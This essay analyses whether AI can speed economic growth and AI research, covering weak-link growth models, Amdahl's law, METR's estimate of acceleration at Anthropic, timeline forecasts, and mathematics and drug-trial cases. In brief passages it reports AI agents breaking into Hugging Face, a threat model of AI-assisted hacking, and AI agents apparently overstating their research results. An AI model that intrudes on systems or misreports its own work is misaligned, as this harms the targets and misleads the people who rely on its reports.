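Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, complains that nothing in this model is particular to AI, since a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. His most important objection concerns *directed innovation*. In the model, each new idea makes machines better at every task in the same proportion, but in reality automating a task that holds back everything else would be very profitable, so research should flow to that task.

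Farboodi, Koh and Xia's *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) supports him. In their model, machines improve at a task by collecting data on it. When tasks are hard to substitute, firms put more capital into the tasks with the least data, because those are the bottlenecks, and automation eventually reaches every task. In this model, a low $\sigma$ makes weak links reduce output more while they last, but it also makes them disappear sooner.

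The same incentive existed throughout the period that Jones and Tonetti measured, yet machines took over only about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks a year. The critics do have a reason to expect the incentive to work better now, because AI is more general than earlier machines such as the loom, which could not learn to keep accounts however much someone would have paid for it.

Coey also suggests adding "digital workers", a separate stock of AI labour that grows with investment. Machines and people are already interchangeable within each task of the model, so this changes the outcome only if digital workers can do the slow tasks, which is the point in dispute. His objection that AI can also help people within a task is stronger. If AI makes an electrician faster at rewiring without replacing her, people improve at the slow tasks by more than 0.5 percent a year. In the case where 3 percent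 of tasks always need people, growth in the very long run equals the rate at which people improve at those tasks. Raising that rate to 3 percent would turn near-stagnation into growth faster than America's historical average.

Redesigning work can also remove a task, as barcodes did at the checkout. Jones and Tonetti's list contains only tasks that existed in 1950 and still exist, so it leaves out tasks that firms have since abolished or invented. They treat new technology as new ways of doing old tasks, and point out that when tasks are complements, a new task is another potential weak link.

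### Could AI-heavy products grow on their own?

The economy can't avoid slow tasks if every product needs one, but products differ. An AI-made film might need no human step, while a haircut needs a person throughout. *Comment on Barnett 2025*, a forum post, models an economy that makes a consumer product from accounting and bricklaying, which use the same two inputs in different ways. The elasticity of substitution between the inputs can be very low within bricklaying but higher across the whole economy, because buyers can switch towards whatever needs less of the scarce input.

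Suppose households spend half their money on products that AI could supply entirely, perhaps through firms with no employees. If the elasticity of substitution between these products and all others is 0.5, even an unlimited supply of them can only double total output. If it is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. The gain therefore depends on what people want to buy as well as on what AI can do.

The fall in computers' share of income supports the economists' view that buyers do not readily swap services such as concerts and nursing for cheap computing. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version in which new products appear over time, and report that it gave many of the same predictions. Still, computers needed a person's work in nearly every use, and an AI that supplies a finished service would not, so the past may understate how far buyers would switch.

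### What if automation comes much faster?

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, *GATE* (2025), gives far higher numbers. In the model, investment buys computing power, which lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires automating roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

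GATE also has weak links, so fast growth in it is a series of one-time gains in quick succession. With $\sigma = 0.3$ and workers free to move, unlimited AI labour on 30 percent of tasks raises output by at most 66 percent. That is less than three years of growth at 20 percent, and the economy must keep automating more tasks to continue growing that fast. By the same arithmetic as in the historical accounting, 20 percent growth from automation alone requires AI to take over about 14 percent of the remaining tasks each year, eight times the rate that ChatGPT estimated for the past. GATE's own settings may be looser, which would lower the requirement.

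In a review of GATE, the economist Ben Golub credits the model with showing how investment in digital workers can expand the supply of labour, within limits set by complementary tasks and adjustment costs. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges two bigger problems. The model assumes that AI without a body can do all human work, though much of it would need robots, and at the default settings it immediately devotes 20 percent of world output to AI investment. However, GATE also leaves out progress in all other technologies, which would speed up growth.

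Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, also sees robots as the crux. He expects machines that can do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. He argues that the elasticity stops mattering once no essential task depends on human labour. This is consistent with Jones and Tonetti's equations, in which growth explodes under full automation.

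McCluskey says that putting his assumptions into their model should reproduce his forecast, but he doesn't run the numbers. A rough calculation can start from the model's assumptions that the economy invests 20 percent of its output, capital is worth 2.5 years of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. The stock of machines then grows by $0.20/2.5 - 0.05 = 3$ percent a year. If machines did every task from 2030 and improved by 10 percent a year, as in the computer-like simulation, output would grow by about 13 percent at first. As output rose relative to the stock of machines, the same 20 percent would add proportionally more to that stock, and by 2040 growth would reach about 26 percent. That is close to his figure, even without counting any speed-up in research, so the disagreement is almost entirely about when machines will do every task.

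His evidence for the date is weaker. He relies on METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software tasks, and claims that the pattern will extend to physical work. He thinks robot software already learns about as well as people do and mainly needs more data and computing power, and he cites two papers on dexterity. The visual errors that leading models still make suggest that he overrates how well it learns. He fairly objects that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could have had much effect.

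In more recent figures from the Remote Labor Index, the share of freelance projects that AI could not match fell by two fifths in 13 months. If the whole economy automated at a similar rate, even GATE's projections would look low. But the index measures what AI can do, not what clients have stopped paying people for, and it covers only computer work. Chad Jones notes that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the American defence agency DARPA's 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

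Taylor mentions weak links other than human labour, such as land and natural resources, which AI can't create, and the slowness of political and organisational change. McCluskey accepts that limits such as energy will still slow growth after 2030. Neither estimates the size of these limits. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

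### Slow benefits and quick harms

Chad Jones thinks weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the harms forward. Getting rich requires strengthening nearly every link in the chain, whereas someone who wants to do damage has to break only one. For example, he says, a person could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

With $\sigma = 0.3$, the formula implies that unlimited software would add 0.9 percent to output. Losing half of the software the economy uses would cut output by about 3 percent, and losing 90 percent would cut it by about half. A real economy has backups and would find workarounds, so the exact figures mean little, but whenever $\sigma$ is low, losing much of the software would lower output by more than unlimited software would raise it.

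An attack is also a chain of tasks, though, and can have weak links. Making a dangerous virus takes laboratory work that a language model can't do, while hacking is done entirely in software. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, long before AI had transformed any industry. Jones's argument is therefore most worrying for attacks on computer systems, where models are strongest. In his May slides, he says it would be easy to justify spending a third of one percent of American GDP, about \$100 billion, on AI safety, and he argues that AI companies racing one another don't bear all the risks they create.

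## Whether uneven AI can automate research

In these growth models, slow tasks limit output only until machines can do them, and how long that takes depends on research, most of all research on AI. If AI speeds up AI research, it might remove its own weak spots, including those that keep people necessary in other work. But the steps of a research project depend on one another, and AI does some of them far better than others.

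### What one slow step costs

Suppose that AI does a share $f$ of the work in a project $s$ times as fast as before, while the rest takes as long as ever. A project that used to take one year now takes $1-f$ years for the unchanged part and $f/s$ years for the faster part, so the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law.

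| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

If AI does half the work of a research project ten times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of only 1.8, and if it does 90 percent of the work at unlimited speed, the factor is 10. As in the growth models, extending AI to another part of the work soon helps more than speeding up the parts it already does.

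Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, worked out what this implies for research across a whole economy. Let $A$ be the level of technology, $S$ the number of scientists and $\beta$ the share of research tasks that machines do. Once machines produce so much at their tasks that those tasks no longer limit anything, technology improves at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{\phi} \, S \left(\frac{1}{1-\beta}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

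The last factor is the focus effect for scientists, where $\sigma$ is now the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. The exponent $\phi$ describes how past discoveries affect later ones. If $\phi$ is below 1, the same effort brings smaller percentage gains as technology advances.

With a fixed number of scientists, $\phi = -2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, research effort grows by about 10 percent a year if machines take over 5 percent of the remaining research tasks each year. This supports growth in technology of $10/(1-\phi) \approx 3.3$ percent a year for as long as the automation continues. If automation stops at 90 percent of tasks, after about 45 years, research effort ends up a hundred times as large as at the start, but growth in technology fades towards zero. As in the economy as a whole, automating most of the work gives a huge but one-time gain. If machines take over all research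 tasks, more machines can do more research, and growth can accelerate as long as ideas don't become harder to find too quickly.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* applies a similar model to AI research alone and distinguishes two effects of a technical advance. It can let the same chips supply more research effort, or it can shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share is 20 percent and $\sigma$ is 0.5, the first effect alone can raise research effort to at most $(1/0.2)^2 = 25$ times what people would manage without AI. If each doubling of the technology also cuts the human-only share by about 30 percent, the first doubling lowers the share to 14 percent and raises the ceiling to 50, and each further doubling of the technology doubles the ceiling again. The outcome for AI research therefore depends on whether better models can do the steps at which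 earlier models were weak.

### AI at each step of AI research

AI research involves choosing questions, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. Of these tasks, AI has changed coding the most. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He has to assume that each line of code is as good and does as much as it used to, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

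Agents now run many of the experiments too. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

People still do most of the choosing and judging. At OpenAI, they set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. Academic scientists seem to divide the work similarly. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it for directions to explore, but when developing a specific research question, they typically brought their own idea and asked for help refining or evaluating it. After about a third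 of requests, they followed up to have the answer clarified, checked or revised, and they did so more often when the request required more expertise.

This division fits Wei's rule that AI is easiest to train on work that is easy to check, because a researcher may need months to find out that a question was not worth asking. METR's November update also supports this division, since METR staff found no use for any of the AI tests that models had designed.

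Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested all four steps together. They gave leading models a research problem on which a recent paper had made progress by training a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the paper and had to find a new method that worked as well. Their best efforts achieved 15 percent of the paper's gain, although the agents spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. According to the article's subtitle, AI "will claim otherwise", which suggests that judging results was one of the weak steps. This early version of the test used a single paper for comparison, so results on other problems might be better or worse. The agents could code and run experiments, but that was not enough to complete a whole project.

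### An estimate from inside Anthropic

AI can speed up research a great deal without finishing a project alone. The best public evidence of how much comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main findings:

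- Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.
- On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of general capability, scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.
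- AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.
- AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life".

The estimate could be badly off. The index consists of well-specified tasks, which AI does best, so it may overstate progress on everything else. Outsiders also can't check it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR's staff saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks.

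The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was mainly surprised that so many other people were surprised. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he writes that six weeks earlier Anthropic had itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. He also points out that the scores of publicly released models alone could be read as a single jump followed by ordinary progress. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, which makes it hard for outsiders to follow.

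### How much faster are the researchers?

If overall progress has doubled, the researchers themselves must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much. She works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic project. Her argument has three steps:

1. AI progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. Suppose that algorithms contribute 60 to 80 percent of it, as *My picture of the present in AI* suggests, and that the rest continues at its old pace. Overall progress then doubles only if algorithms improve 2.3 to 2.7 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for doubt about METR's figures.
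2. Better algorithms need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays on trend, progress rises with the square root of labour. A factor of 2 to 3 therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks it may now have to be about tenfold.

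A tenfold speed-up here means that each researcher gets ten days' work done each day. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff, in informal polls, put their latest speed-up at about twelvefold.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first accepted this reasoning, but then worked out that even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than give up its best models. (The figure fits a rule that making everyone $x$ times as fast is worth as much as having $x^2$ times as many people, since $1 - 1/49 \approx 0.98$.) He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to that trade.

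OpenAI surveyed its own researchers for *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). By Tadepalli's account, the median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount to keep using the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. That implies a speed-up of about $\sqrt{1/0.6} \approx 1.3$, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, was already helping researchers, so the gain over having no AI must be larger. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be higher than the survey implies, but not by much.

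Amdahl's law gives another reason to doubt the highest figures. To make a researcher 10 times as fast, AI would have to take over tasks that used to fill at least 90 percent of the researcher's time, even if it did them instantly. That is unlikely while people still choose the questions and judge the results, unless those steps took very little time to begin with or AI has made them much faster too.

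Honest self-reports can also mislead. Suppose a researcher spends half of each day coding and half thinking, and AI makes the coding ten times as fast. If she keeps the same hours, she now does in a day what would have taken $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 = 5.5$ days without AI, and she might well report a 5.5-fold speed-up. But a project that needs the old mix of coding and thinking gets done only 1.8 times as fast. Some of the extra code is surely useful, so the true speed-up is between the two numbers. This could explain much of the gap between Anthropic's polls and OpenAI's survey, though the companies may also differ.

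### Can AI labour make up for scarce computing power?

Cotra's second step assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between labour and computing power for experiments. The table shows how much that assumption matters, with research effort expressed as a multiple of its starting level, computing power held fixed and the two inputs weighted equally.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Limit |
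|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | None |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate from AI company data of the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, and their two models gave opposite results. In the baseline model, labour and computing power substitute easily for each other, so AI that improves AI could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. The second model accounts for the growing computing power needed for experiments at the scale of the largest models. Its elasticity is close to 0, so extra labour adds almost nothing without extra chips. The data on computing power and wages were limited and can't show which model is right.

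The two models differ on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If a method that works on a small AI model also works on a large one, a thousand AI researchers can test ideas using few chips. If some methods work only at full size, each test of them takes a large share of a company's chips, no matter how many researchers it has.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the evidence from Anthropic counts against the most extreme view, in which extra labour barely helps. Progress there roughly doubled, probably because of AI, while computing power for training grew no faster than before. But he considers it quite plausible that computing power will limit progress to several times today's pace, and METR's evidence doesn't test that. As the table shows, ten times the labour gives 2.7 times the research effort at an elasticity of 0.8 and 3.2 times at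 an elasticity of 1, a difference too small to detect given METR's wide range. With a thousand times the labour, an elasticity of 1 gives nearly four times as much research effort as 0.8.

Tadepalli objects that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training but not for experiments. He thinks faster growth in computing power for experiments is extremely likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth of computing power for experiments makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI's help stays the same. Multiplying this by the 1.12 from OpenAI's survey gives about 1.4. That matches METR's estimate when it includes other developers' models, but it is well below METR's main figure of 2. Either that figure is too high, or AI helps a good deal more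 than the survey implies.

Besides computing power for experiments, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists four possible limits: human labour for the steps that AI can't do, computing power for running the AI researchers, computing power for training, and data. A company that relieves one of these can then be held back by another.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast timelines had become only slightly shorter. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave a *superhuman AI researcher* only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The term means roughly that a company would do better with AI researchers and no people than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.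 An AI that is excellent at three steps of research but very bad at the fourth would not qualify.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds on 10 November, five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all forecast that superhuman AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They interpret METR's figures as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone, five months ahead of their own scenario. They put the chance that AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent, and they urge an industry-wide pause.

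| What the method extends or adjusts | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent improvement in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing and judging research | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-ups that staff report for themselves | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Gain in software research for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
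| The group's full model, using only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The first four methods leave out the speedup from further automation, so if the trends are real, their dates may be too late. But nearly all the rows use data from Anthropic or METR's reading of it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent sources would be.

The earliest date, February, is the least reliable. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance to an acceleration of 1.7 by November, so the February date comes from the small set of simulations that ran unusually fast. If the model was wrong for a reason it doesn't represent, selecting its fastest runs won't fix that. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but could not reach a strong conclusion.

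OpenAI has more inside knowledge than the forecasters, and its goal is less ambitious than their predictions. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Companies can beat their own targets, and OpenAI delivered its AI research intern on time.

Tadepalli's main objection is about what happens after AI research is automated. Lifland and colleagues treat the step from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts at everything as one more research milestone. People who expect slower progress often think this step depends on gathering data in fields outside AI research, which takes time however good the researchers are. On this view, an AI could be the best AI researcher in the world and still lack the data it needs to do someone's taxes. METR's report has no bearing on whether they are right.

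Tadepalli also points to Google, whose latest models have caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's own measurements of research automation look more like OpenAI's than like what METR reports about Anthropic. If AI's help with research were already decisive, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. He concedes that Google's unreleased models may still trail its competitors'.

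Davidson is also less confident than the AI Futures Project that progress will keep accelerating once AI research is fully automated, and thinks it could go either way. He thinks such automation has moved closer and would make AI progress much faster even if the pace then levelled off. His view seems about right on the evidence so far. The case for a large speed-up at Anthropic is fairly good, but the case for 2027 depends on several trends from one company continuing through the steps where AI is weakest.

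### Mathematics, where computers can check the answer

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model. The papers solved or made progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, most of them with a single prompt, so the model solved or made progress on about 9 percent.

In mathematics, a 91 percent failure rate wastes little more than computing time, provided that someone can tell the failures from the successes, though a worker who failed that often would be useless in most jobs. If every failed attempt had produced a wrong proof that took a mathematician one day to refute, refuting them all would have taken more than 14 working years. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language in far less time, and about 45 percent of the papers came with such code,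 according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). That still left roughly 400 papers for people to read. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error the day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026).

The model's weak judgement about which problems it could solve hardly mattered here, because OpenAI could afford to let it try them all. Most of the successes needed no human work between posing the problem and receiving the paper. But people chose the 4,000 problems, so the model automated proofs end to end, but not mathematics as a whole.

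Work on elliptic curves, a kind of equation that number theorists study, shows a limit of AI-assisted search. A curve's *rank* measures how rich its set of rational solutions is. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. AI is well suited to finding such curves because a search can try enormous numbers of candidates and anyone can check the result. But nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and finding more record curves can't settle that.

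The race to find elliptic curves of higher rank shows that a field can set records every few weeks without getting closer to answering the question that makes them interesting, which is whether ranks have an upper limit. Answering it would take a proof. This is a limit of searching and not necessarily of AI, since OpenAI's model produced proofs for other open problems in October.

### Medicine, where the trials take years

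The slowest step in drug research is clinical testing, which a better AI model can't do. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to find drugs, announced in early 2021 that it had gone from choosing a biological target to a candidate drug for lung scarring in about 18 months. The first patient in the phase 3 trial of that drug, now called rentosertib, received a dose on 9 September 2026, more than five years later. Regulators normally require a phase 3 trial, which is large, before approval. The company calls this the first phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. According to *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (2026), the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

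Rentosertib will have taken about nine years to go from candidate to approval. Suppose finding the candidate would have taken 4.5 years without AI, so the whole project would have taken 13.5. Cutting the search to 1.5 years makes the project 1.3 times as fast. If AI found the candidate instantly, the project would still be only 1.5 times as fast, because testing the drug takes two thirds of the original 13.5 years, and patients with a slow disease need months of treatment before anyone can see whether it helps.

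Amdahl's law limits how much faster each drug can be developed, but companies can test several at once. If AI supplies ten times as many good candidates, more drugs can reach patients each year even though none arrives much sooner. The limits are then the number of patients and hospitals willing to take part in trials and the money to pay for the trials.

AI might also choose better candidates. If one in ten drugs that enter trials is approved, raising that to one in five would double the number of new drugs without speeding up any trial. Rentosertib can't show whether AI does this, because one drug's result can't establish a success rate. That will take phase 3 results from dozens of AI-designed drugs.
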